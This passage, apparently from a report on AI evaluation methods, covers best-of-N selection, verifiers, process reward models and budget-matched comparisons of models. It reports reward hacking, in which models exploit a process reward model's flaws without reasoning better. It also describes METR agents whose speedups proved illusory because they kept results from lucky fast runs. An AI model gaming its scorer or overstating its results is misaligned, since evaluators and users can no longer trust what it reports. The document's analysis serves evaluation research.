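
An evaluator can look for the best N by experiment. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the average true quality of the selected answers changes direction at most once as N grows, so if it rises and then falls, it has a single peak. Their method, HedgeTune, finds that peak using answers that have both a reward model's score and a true score. These answers should come from tasks outside the benchmark. Otherwise the evaluator is tuning the system with the benchmark's answer key, which is a mild form of oracle feedback.

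Soft best-of-N chooses a sample at random but favours high scores, with each sample's chance proportional to e<sup>λr</sup>, where r is its score. When λ is 10 and the only two samples score 0.9 and 0.8, the system picks the first 73% of the time. A larger λ brings the method closer to ordinary best-of-N, and when λ is zero the system ignores the scores.

Huang and colleagues proposed a related method, inference-time pessimism, which also selects at random but limits how strongly a high score can favour an answer that the model rarely gives. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest one, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from best-of-N. The method therefore protects against a bad reward model and gives up little of the gain from a good one. Most of its other advantages in the experiment were too small to distinguish from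 chance.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute that best-of-N needs replacing. The earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, showed that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible average quality even with the ideal N. Sriraman and Block argue that for open-ended writing, we can observe only which of two answers people prefer, not a true numerical quality. If the aim is to win as many such comparisons as possible, and the reward model usually agrees with the true preference, then best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method.

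The two papers agree that too many samples can lead best-of-N to choose worse answers. They also agree that a well-chosen N makes best-of-N close to optimal on tasks with only right and wrong answers, which most capability benchmarks use. On such tasks, an evaluator will therefore usually gain more from a better verifier and a sensible N than from a more complicated way of choosing answers.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

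For some tasks, a good verifier needs little compute. A completed Sudoku takes seconds to check, however long it took to solve. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, studied a more practical case, in which an agent searches the web for an obscure fact. One question asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about other games in the same series. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but checking a suggested title against the clues takes only a few.

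The researchers counted the search-tool calls a model made to find an answer and to check one. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of such questions, the open model GLM-4.5 needed 75.3 calls on average to find an answer and 18.0 to check it. The difference was smaller on GAIA, a set of easier tasks for general assistants, where GLM-4.5 needed 17.4 calls to find an answer and 10.6 to check it. Another open model, K2, needed nearly as many calls on GAIA to check an answer (5.8) as to find one (6.2).

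On a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5's coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, rose from 16% with one attempt to 67% with 32. But majority voting over the 32 attempts got only 40.8% right. The same model then acted as a verifier, with a new prompt to search for evidence on each condition in the question and give a confidence score.

| GLM-4.5 on 100 BrowseComp questions | Accuracy | Additional tool calls |
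|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 attempts | 35.7% | none |
| Majority vote over 32 attempts | 40.8% | about 560 |
| Weighted vote over 8 attempts, with verifier | 45% | about 100 |

Verification raised accuracy more than extra attempts did, with less than a fifth of the additional tool calls. The difference between 40.8% and 45% is only about four of the 100 questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but K2 showed the same pattern. More attempts raised its accuracy from about 10% to 15.2% with roughly 370 additional calls, while a verifier raised it to 18% with about 77.

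Each check saved less here than the 75.3 and 18.0 calls suggest. Going from 8 attempts to 32 took 560 more calls, or about 23 for each added attempt. Checking eight answers took 100 calls, or about 12 each, which is about half as many as an attempt instead of a quarter. This experiment limited each attempt to 50 tool calls, which may explain the difference. An evaluator should measure how many tokens verification uses in the runs that produce the score, and include them in the token budget.

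Checking an answer can also be harder than producing it. Zeng and colleagues note that writing a program can be fairly easy, while showing that it has no security flaws may take a full audit. Extra samples can therefore be valuable to an attacker, who can test each exploit by running it, but nearly useless to a developer who wants secure code.

### What a buyer can reproduce from a release score

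Zeng and colleagues combined longer attempts, parallel attempts and verification into systems they named "Heavy". GLM-4.5 Heavy scored 54.0% on BrowseComp, while GLM-4.5 alone scored 19% on the 100-question sample with one ordinary attempt. A buyer who read only the higher score would greatly overestimate how well the plain model does when asked each question once.

In this case, the buyer could build something similar. GLM-4.5 is open, and the verifier is the same model with a different prompt, which the researchers published. The buyer would also need a web search tool and K2, which the researchers used to organise the pages the search returned. The 54.0% is therefore the score of a system that uses two models, although only one appears in its name.

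How much of a published score a buyer can reproduce depends on what selected the answers.

| What selected the answer | What a buyer of the plain model can do |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Repeat it, if the developer gives the number of samples |
| Unit tests | Repeat it on tasks where the buyer has equally good tests |
| The same model as judge, with a published prompt | Repeat it by paying for the extra calls |
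| A private scoring model | Draw the same number of samples, but choose among them with another verifier |
| The benchmark's answer key | Get a comparable result only where the task itself reveals success |

A private verifier can account for much of a model's score. In the earlier example, ten samples and a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers gave 51.0% right answers and 25.5% wrong ones. If the buyer used the same model and number of samples, but a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and is otherwise the same, the buyer's system would return 31.9% right answers and 63.8% wrong ones. With no verifier, it would return 10% right answers.

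Readers can't tell from a label such as "high" or "max" in a benchmark table whether each answer was chosen from several candidates, and Google doesn't disclose how Deep Think chooses.

A developer can show the difference by publishing the score for one attempt next to the score after selection, along with the number of samples, the type of verifier and the rule for cases where no answer passes. Hariri and colleagues also recommend counting verifier calls separately from samples, because some methods compare every candidate with every other. With 100 candidates, this can require 4,950 comparisons.

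Keeping a verifier private does little to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability. The method that Cobbe and colleagues published needs only a set of tasks with known answers, so a well-resourced actor could train their own verifier. An evaluator who wants to measure what such an actor could do should test the model with the best verifier available, and use the single-attempt score to describe what a buyer gets without a verifier.

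## How process reward models work and what they do to a score

Most of the verifiers described so far score a finished answer, after the model has used its tokens. A process reward model scores each step, so a system can drop a bad line of reasoning early and use the remaining tokens on a better one. The evaluation score then reflects two trained models: the model under test and the process reward model that influences its answer as it writes.

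### Two meanings of a step score

A step's score can measure whether the step is valid or how likely the model is to reach a correct answer from that point. Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and starts by adding them one at a time. "1 + 2 = 3" is valid, but a model that continues this way will probably make a mistake before the end. Conversely, a model may miscalculate in one step but still be likely to reach a correct answer because it will probably check its work and correct the error.

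As probabilities, the two scores for step t are

validity: v<sub>t</sub> = P( step t is right | the problem and the earlier steps )

value: q<sub>t</sub> = P( the final answer will be right | the problem and all steps up to t )

Value also depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong model may reach the correct answer from a partial solution where a weak one would fail, so value scores learned from one model can be wrong for another.

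*VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several academic subjects, mostly labels steps for validity. A step can earn the best label even if it leads in the wrong direction, as long as it is accurate and reasonable. Other reward models score progress, meaning the change in value, and V and colleagues list PAV as one such method. On this measure, a step that raises the chance of success from 30% to 45% scores higher than one that leaves it at 80%.

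### Training on human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome reward models on GSM8K's school math problems, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Annotators saw each problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. All earlier steps counted as correct, and the marked step and everything after it counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

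The researchers then drew 96 solutions per problem and chose an answer in three ways.

| What chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The process reward model was barely better than the outcome reward model. The last column is noisy because annotators often disagreed. For the process reward model, it ranges from 0.5% if both annotators had to see an error to 6.5% if one was enough. The outcome reward model's scores also agreed more closely with the step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, so it had learned more about reasoning than its labels contained. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

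In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process reward models on MATH, whose contest problems are harder than GSM8K's. They collected PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on solution steps written by GPT-4, and used it to train a process reward model. When this model chose among sampled solutions, their system solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test, significantly more than with an outcome reward model. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) suggests that the advantage is larger on MATH because GSM8K's problems take fewer steps, so checking each step helps less.

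### Training on automatic labels

Human labels are expensive, so Shao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a model. For each step of a solution, their software had a 7-billion-parameter model complete the solution eight times from that point. These completions are called rollouts. The software compared their final answers with the known answer and turned the result into a label in one of two ways:

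soft label = the share of rollouts that reach the right answer

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches it, otherwise 0

If three of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Hard labels can overrate weak steps. With eight rollouts, a step from which the model has only a 10% chance of success has a 57% chance of getting a hard label of 1, and more rollouts raise that chance. When Shao and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four rollouts, and less often with more. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones as rollouts increased, but reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

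The method gave them about 440,000 labelled solutions. They then had three models write 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Process reward model with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

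The process reward model beat the outcome reward model by 1.7 to 4.1 points, and voting added about one more point. On GSM8K, the process reward model led by 1.4 points or less.

Later work has tried to improve automatic labels. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they can be less accurate than labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. Consensus filtering, which combines rollouts with the judge's assessment, can make them more reliable. V and colleagues also describe FOVER, which gets its labels from formal verification software that checks steps by logical rules.

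### Reward models that write a critique first

Early process reward models returned a number for each step. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), GenPRM writes out its reasoning before judging a step, so a reader can see which error it flagged. ThinkPRM takes a similar approach, using synthetic data to train a model that already reasons at length.

*ScalePRM* (2025) tested whether process reward models provide better training rewards when they write out their reasoning before scoring. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks when trained with rewards from a model that reasoned first, and 44.1% when trained with rewards from one that didn't. About a third of that gap comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, where the difference was one problem out of 30 each year.

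Critiques also use tokens. If a reward model generates 200 tokens about every 50-token step, it generates four times as many tokens as the model it evaluates.

### Combining the step scores

To choose between complete solutions, a system has to reduce each one's step scores to a single number, and the rule it uses can change which solution it picks. Suppose one solution has eight steps that each score 0.95, and another has three steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70. Taking the lowest step score favors the first solution, 0.95 to 0.70, while multiplying the step scores favors the second, about 0.69 to 0.66.

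| Rule | Eight steps | Three steps | Solution chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all scores | 0.66 | 0.69 | three steps |
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.70 | eight steps |
| Score of the last step | 0.95 | 0.70 | eight steps |

The choice of rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses this product. If each score is a value, the last one already estimates the chance that the answer is right, and multiplying it by the others would count the same uncertainty several times.

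In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used value scores, which estimate the chance of success, and found that the last step's score worked better than the product or minimum of all the steps' scores. Shao and colleagues used the minimum, although their labels also measured the chance of success.

Multiplying the step scores also penalises long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give 0.36, compared with 0.66 for eight. Some systems split solutions into steps at blank lines, so a model that uses more blank lines can get a lower score for the same reasoning. An evaluator should therefore report how the system divides a solution into steps as well as how it combines the scores.

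### Searching step by step

A process reward model can also guide the solution while the model writes it. In beam search, the method that Snell and colleagues studied most closely, the system keeps several partial solutions and extends only the best. With 16 candidates and a beam width of 4, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 different first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best four.
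3. The model writes four different next steps for each of those, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. The system repeats the scoring and extending until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.
5. It chooses among the 16 final answers by weighted voting.

An idealised case shows why this can help. Suppose a problem takes five steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and it can't recover from a mistake. A complete attempt succeeds once in 32 tries, so 16 independent attempts contain a right answer only 40% of the time. Beam search with a perfect verifier would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, and both methods have the model write 80 steps. But if the verifier is imperfect and all four steps kept after the first round contain a mistake, all 16 final answers will be wrong.

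Lookahead search is meant to make the scores more accurate. Before scoring a step, the system lets the model continue for up to k more steps, then scores the position it reaches and uses that score for the original step. Snell and colleagues count this as using k + 1 times as many samples as beam search, so with k = 3, a budget of 256 samples covers only 64 candidates.

One study tested best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* and a process reward model trained on rollouts. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than best-of-N at large budgets. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same budget.

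The results also depended on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest level. Choosing the best method for each level nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 samples instead of 64.

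That saving excludes the compute used to estimate how hard each problem is. The researchers used 2,048 samples per problem for this, 128 times the 16-sample budget. They also tested a version that judged difficulty using the reward model's scores instead of the answer key, but it needed the same 2,048 samples. To get the fourfold saving in practice, a buyer would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

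Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its own answers. About 38% of correct answers became wrong in the next revision, so the system still needed voting or a verifier to choose among the versions. The system did best on easy problems when it used all its test-time compute for revisions, and on harder ones when it divided that compute between revisions and fresh attempts. At equal total compute, the small model with extra test-time compute could beat a model about 14 times larger, but the larger model did better on the hardest problems.

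### Later comparisons, and process reward models for agents

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports larger effects. With the best search method for each case, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on the same 500-problem test, MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The best method depended on the model, the reward model and the problem's difficulty. The tests used mathematics contest problems, the area where process reward models have had the most training data.

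*Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines search with revision. At each step, the model writes several candidates and the system uses the reward model's scores to pick one. If the chosen candidate's score is low, the model revises it, and the system keeps the revision only if it scores higher. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 51.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.1%. The gap is about five questions, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

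*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) weakly supports Snell and colleagues' finding on difficulty. It reports that with 32 samples, beam search with a process reward model solved 63.1% of hard problems, against 55.4% for best-of-N with an outcome reward model. On easy problems, beam search did slightly worse, at 87.4% against 89.7%. The paper is unreliable in places because it defines difficulty inconsistently and claims that step-level scoring wins on both kinds of problem at the larger budget, which its own figures contradict.

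An agent's actions are harder to score than the steps of a mathematical solution. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that nobody can say for certain whether a single action was correct, so a reward model has to learn from how the whole task turned out. Rollouts then become expensive. Labelling one 50-step attempt with eight rollouts per step takes 400 continuations, which average about half the length of the task. They add up to about 200 full attempts, which would cost about $2,000 at the average of $10 per attempt that AISI paid on its cybersecurity tasks.

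Searching over actions also requires a way to undo them or to score them before they happen. An attacker can restore a private copy of a server after a failed step, but cannot restore someone else's network. *RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward model to score several movements that a robot might make, and the robot carries out only the one with the highest score. Dai and colleagues trained the model to give higher scores to movements closer to an expert's. Closeness is easy to measure, but rewarding it penalises different movements that would have worked just as well. They report higher success rates on a range of tasks.

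For agents that search for documents, *PRO-Step* trains a process reward model to judge both whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved text supports it.

### A score that belongs to two models

Snell and colleagues first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K. Even best-of-N sampling was enough to exploit the reward model's mistakes, probably because it had been trained on GPT-4's solutions but was scoring PaLM 2's. So they trained a new one on PaLM 2's output.

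A reward model can also go out of date when the model whose answers it scores improves. Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve Mistral-7B, a small open model, and tested it before and after on the 500 MATH problems, again with 256 samples per problem.

| What chose the answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| Process reward model | 37.3% | 41.1% |
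| Process reward model with voting | 38.3% | 43.5% |

The process reward model, used alone, was 2.2 points better than voting before the training and 1.2 points worse after it. Shao and colleagues think the reward model was no longer strong enough for the improved model. Similarly, they found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model judging a 70-billion-parameter model did worse than a majority vote.

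An evaluator who reuses last year's reward model to compare a new release with the old one may therefore understate the improvement. If two developers each use their own reward model, part of the gap between their scores may come from the reward models.

### Use outside the domain of the labels

ProcessBench tests a verifier directly by measuring whether it can find the first wrong step in a solution. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), the main findings were that process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. *BioPRM* (2026) cites both ProcessBench and PRMBench, another test of this kind, as evidence of the limits of trained step verifiers. A more recent benchmark, Hard2Verify, tests step verification on mathematics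 at the frontier of what models can do.

Some results suggest that process reward models can transfer beyond their training data. Shao and colleagues tested their method on a Hungarian school-leaving exam that was not in the training data, and the process reward model scored 9 points higher out of 100 than the outcome reward model. However, the exam had only 33 questions and was also in mathematics. The GPQA Diamond result is better evidence of transfer, because Chang and colleagues used a reward model trained for mathematics to guide answers about science.

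In a test of dangerous capabilities, it matters what domain the reward model was trained on. If a mathematics reward model doesn't improve a model's answers about biology, that shows little about what a reward model specialised in biology could do. Researchers can build such models. *BioPRM*, for example, created step labels for biological laboratory protocols and trained a verifier to check each step. An evaluator who reports that search added nothing should therefore name the reward model and say what it was trained on.

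### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

The over-optimization described earlier can happen at every step of a search. On the easy problems in Snell and colleagues' study, the reward model was mostly right, so a larger search had little to improve and mainly found steps whose scores were too high. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

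*VeriGate* (2026) reports that models trained directly on a process reward model's scores can learn to exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. The released model might then still show behaviors it learned from a reward model during training, even if the release evaluation doesn't use one.

An evaluator can look for this by plotting the reward model's average score and true accuracy at each budget. They should also read the transcripts if the number of steps per solution suddenly changes.

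### Counting the verifier's compute

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the reward model had 7 billion parameters and took up one of the two processors, while the model it guided had 3 billion parameters. Together they had 10 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the model they narrowly beat.

Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so if the reward model reads every token once, it does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as the smaller model did to write them. The cost may be lower than that ratio suggests, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. Chang and colleagues describe verification as significantly cheaper than generation. That may be true of a reward model that only returns a number, but it is less likely for one that writes critiques.

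Krasniqi and colleagues give a formula for the total cost of N samples:

C = N × ( C<sub>gen</sub> + C<sub>ver</sub> )

Here C<sub>gen</sub> is the compute needed to write one solution and C<sub>ver</sub> the compute needed to verify it. If verifying takes half as much compute as writing, a budget that covers 30 unverified samples covers only 20 verified ones. Yet their own experiments equalised only the tokens used for writing. Snell and colleagues measured their budgets in sampled answers, which also leaves out the verifier's compute. A fair comparison would give majority voting the extra samples that the verifier's compute could have produced.

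### Whether reinforcement learning has made them unnecessary

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that process reward models could help to rank answers or guide a search, but were not worth their extra computation in its large-scale reinforcement learning. It trained its R1 model with rule-based checks of the finished output instead.

Other researchers have met problems that make this result plausible. Automatic step labels can be inaccurate, models exploit the scores, and it can be hard to say what counts as a step. Chang and colleagues left out models trained with reinforcement learning because those models' reasoning before the final answer has no clear step-by-step structure.

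A reasoning model may do much of the search itself, within its chain of thought. Dai and colleagues call this internal test-time scaling, with o1 and R1 as examples, and they call search guided by a process reward model external test-time scaling. On this view, an evaluation with no reward model already measures most of the gain from search, provided that the token budget leaves room for the model's false starts.

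Shao and colleagues' results are a small test of this idea. Combining the process reward model with voting added 3.2 points to Mistral-7B's score before reinforcement learning and 1.2 points afterwards, so the outside verifier had less to add. But the reward model had also become too weak for the model it was scoring, which would produce the same pattern. That training also used rewards from a process reward model, so its benefit had partly moved into the trained model. Without selection, training raised Mistral-7B's score on the full MATH test from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the rewards came from an outcome reward model.

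To argue for verifiers, V and colleagues cite a study which found that using more test-time compute without one is suboptimal, and that the disadvantage grows with the compute budget. This is compatible with DeepSeek's finding because R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, while the methods that did worse in the study, according to Krasniqi and colleagues' summary, used neither verification nor reinforcement learning.

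An evaluator can check whether a process reward model improves a particular model's score by running the model once with a large token budget and once with a process reward model and the same total compute. If the second score isn't clearly higher, the run without the reward model is enough for that domain. The difference is likely to be larger for a model without much reasoning training, or in a field with a good specialised reward model.

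It is not publicly known how much commercial products rely on process reward models. Deep Think, for example, might use a process reward model, an outcome reward model, a general judge or something else. Outsiders can still add a process reward model to a model they run themselves, since Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Chang and colleagues used, is open. If a commercial model hides its reasoning, outsiders can score only the steps that appear in its answer. The developer can test search over the hidden reasoning, and an outside evaluator who needs that result would have to ask for access to the reasoning or for the developer's own comparison.

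## Comparing models and measuring progress at equal budgets

Buyers use published scores to compare models, and governments use them to judge how fast AI is improving. In June 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI used two of the company's models to show how misleading these scores can be. GPT-5.5 was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in the published benchmark table, where each model had run at its own maximum. The gap was large when Brown compared them at the same number of tokens.

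For example, suppose the older model scores 58% after 1 million tokens and the newer one 60% after 250,000. The table shows a gap of 2 points, but if the older model scored only 50% at 250,000 tokens, the gap at that budget is 10 points. The 2-point gap matters to someone who wants the best possible answer regardless of cost, and the 10-point gap to a company that runs the model thousands of times a day.

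When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported that the model beat GPT-5.4 on three coding evaluations while using fewer tokens. One was Expert-SWE, an internal test whose tasks OpenAI estimates take a person a median of 20 hours. But GPT-5.5 is twice the price of GPT-5.4, at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, according to the research company SemiAnalysis. It saves money only on tasks where it needs less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.4. If it needs 60% as many, the customer pays 20% more.

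### What tokens, dollars and clock time distort

Tokens are the easiest unit to hold equal, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can count as more tokens for one model than for another.

Cost in dollars accounts for model size, but it also depends on how companies set their prices. Argon and GPT-6 Astra have the same overall score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon used an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra used 27,000, yet a task cost $1.99 on Argon and $3.26 on Astra. Without Google's launch discount, Argon would cost more per task than Astra, even though neither model would have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower than these two and cost about $0.74 per task, calculated from Artificial Analysis's ratio of its cost to Argon's.

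Clock time matters to anyone with a deadline, but it depends on the hardware and on how busy the company's servers are. It also favours parallel sampling, since eight attempts run side by side take only as long as the slowest one, but you pay for all eight. Nor is time proportional to tokens. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, changing the scaffold cut token use by 49% and made the runs 3.66 times as fast, while a proportional change would have made them only about twice as fast.

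Some costs don't appear in a token count. When METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the computers that ran the agents' experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. An evaluator should record tokens, dollars and time for every run, along with the date of the prices used. A later reader can then recalculate the comparison at new prices, or for an actor who runs an open model on their own hardware and pays no list price.

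### METR's measures

In July 2026, METR published a list of ways to reduce curves of score against spending to a single number. In the formulas, s<sub>A</sub>(x) is the agent's score after spending x, and s<sub>H</sub>(x) is a human's score after spending the same amount. A bar marks a value the evaluator chooses.

| Measure | Formula | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s<sub>A</sub>(x̄) | The score is still rising at x̄ |
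| Score at the plateau | s<sub>A</sub>(x) at the point where the curve flattens | The curve never flattens |
| Spending at a fixed score | s<sub>A</sub><sup>−1</sup>(s̄) | The agent never reaches s̄ |
| Expenditure horizon | the largest x at which s<sub>A</sub>(x) ≥ s<sub>H</sub>(x) | The agent beats humans at every budget, or the two curves are nearly parallel |
| Saving relative to a human | the maximum over x of s<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup>(s<sub>A</sub>(x)) − x | The agent's advantage keeps growing with the budget |

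The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. The saving is the most money someone could save by using the agent instead of paying a person to reach the same score.

In an invented example, Model 1 starts well and improves slowly, while Model 2 starts badly and improves quickly.

| Spending per task | Model 1 | Model 2 |
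|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 25% |
| $10 | 45% | 40% |
| $100 | 50% | 55% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 70% |

The curves cross at about $32, and neither levels off, so there is no plateau score to report. An evaluator who tests at $10 will report that Model 1 is better by 5 points, and one who tests at $100 will report that Model 2 is better by 5 points. The ranking also changes if the evaluator fixes a target score instead of a budget. Model 1 reaches 45% for $10 and Model 2 for about $22, but reaching 55% takes $1,000 with Model 1 and $100 with Model 2.

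Suppose that a human's score rises by one point for every $10 spent. Model 1's expenditure horizon is then about $540 and Model 2's is about $670. The largest possible savings are almost equal, at $445 for Model 1 and $457 for Model 2. Model 2 scores higher on both measures, but neither measure shows which model is better for a customer who plans to spend $5 per task.

The evaluator should therefore publish both curves and say where they cross. The crossing point is hard to measure because the models' scores are close there. In this example, a 3-point error in the gap between their scores would move it from $32 to $16 or $63. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a large shared range, which also prevents a developer from picking the one budget at which its model wins.

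A percentage point matters more at some success rates than at others. Improving from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, which may matter more than going from 40% to 45%. For such cases METR suggests plotting −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%.

### A trial of the expenditure horizon

METR applied the expenditure horizon to the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest behind the training experiments mentioned above. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and called its estimates highly uncertain.

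METR then started agents from the record-setting program of March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to train. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR timed their final programs again, they were no faster than the starting point. Training times vary from run to run, and the agents had kept results from runs that happened to be fast. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

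METR estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of only about 1.2%. The Decoder compares these horizons with the estimated $250,000 of human effort put into the speedrun, and notes that METR did not test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

Running an agent twice does not give twice the gain, even if the agent can beat a human on a budget of $1,000. METR attributes this to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, more spending brings little, while a person can keep making progress. For the same reason, an agent will have a shorter horizon if another agent has already worked on the problem.

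The estimate of human cost could be far off, but METR expects this to affect all models' horizons similarly, so the models' ranking should stay the same. METR is less clear about what happens if a developer has trained its model on the speedrun. It writes in one place that this would make the horizon unrepresentatively short, and in another that it would overstate the agent's returns. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train on the speedrun, so METR recommends measuring horizons on several problems.

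The horizon also covers only agents working alone. A person with an agent's help might do better than either would alone, but METR thinks this is hard to estimate without an experiment comparing people with and without AI.

### How AISI's time horizons change with the budget

AISI tracks progress in hacking with an 80% time horizon, a stricter standard than the 50% horizon that METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the capture-the-flag tasks, AISI found that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

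The budget grew 20-fold and the horizons six- or sevenfold. If running out of tokens had been the only obstacle, the horizons should have grown at least 20-fold, because AISI's earlier fit implies that the tokens a task needs grow no faster than the time a human takes. The models therefore probably failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons. This is a loose inference, since the fit used the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success four times out of five.

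A larger budget also makes progress look faster. For frontier models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one. Over a year, horizons would grow about 5-fold at the smaller budget and 14-fold at the larger one.

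The five months in that example is invented. AISI has published a doubling time of 4.7 months, but it comes from earlier research on models since late 2024, all tested at 2.5 million tokens. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 to get a doubling time of 2.9 months at 50 million tokens would combine a ratio from the past year with a rate from a longer period, and the rate at 2.5 million tokens may have changed in the meantime.

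A low cap does make time horizons easier to estimate, because the estimate needs tasks that the model fails. METR quotes an AISI post explaining that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that time horizons became impossible to calculate. At 50 million tokens the strongest models probably fail few tasks, so the 14-hour figure is likely to be less certain than the 2-hour one. Evaluators need harder tasks to measure a horizon at a large budget.

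### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that no earlier model could, because it succeeds more often on the same tasks, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes before the cap. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects by measuring reach, reliability, and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, a threshold that rules out most lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

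| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | higher | higher | fewer |
| TerminalBench | higher | higher | fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | higher | higher | fewer |
| FrontierMath | higher | higher | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | higher | higher | no clear change |
| HealthBench | higher | no clear change | fewer |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks. The largest gains were on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. On those two and TerminalBench, the gains were concentrated among the harder tasks. AISI also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models had to write their own versions of existing programs. One recent model got further than its predecessors by using up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

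Comparing efficiency is more difficult because newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. A model could use fewer tokens on every task its predecessor solved and still have a higher average token count. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis on only the tasks all the models could solve, and found the same main pattern.

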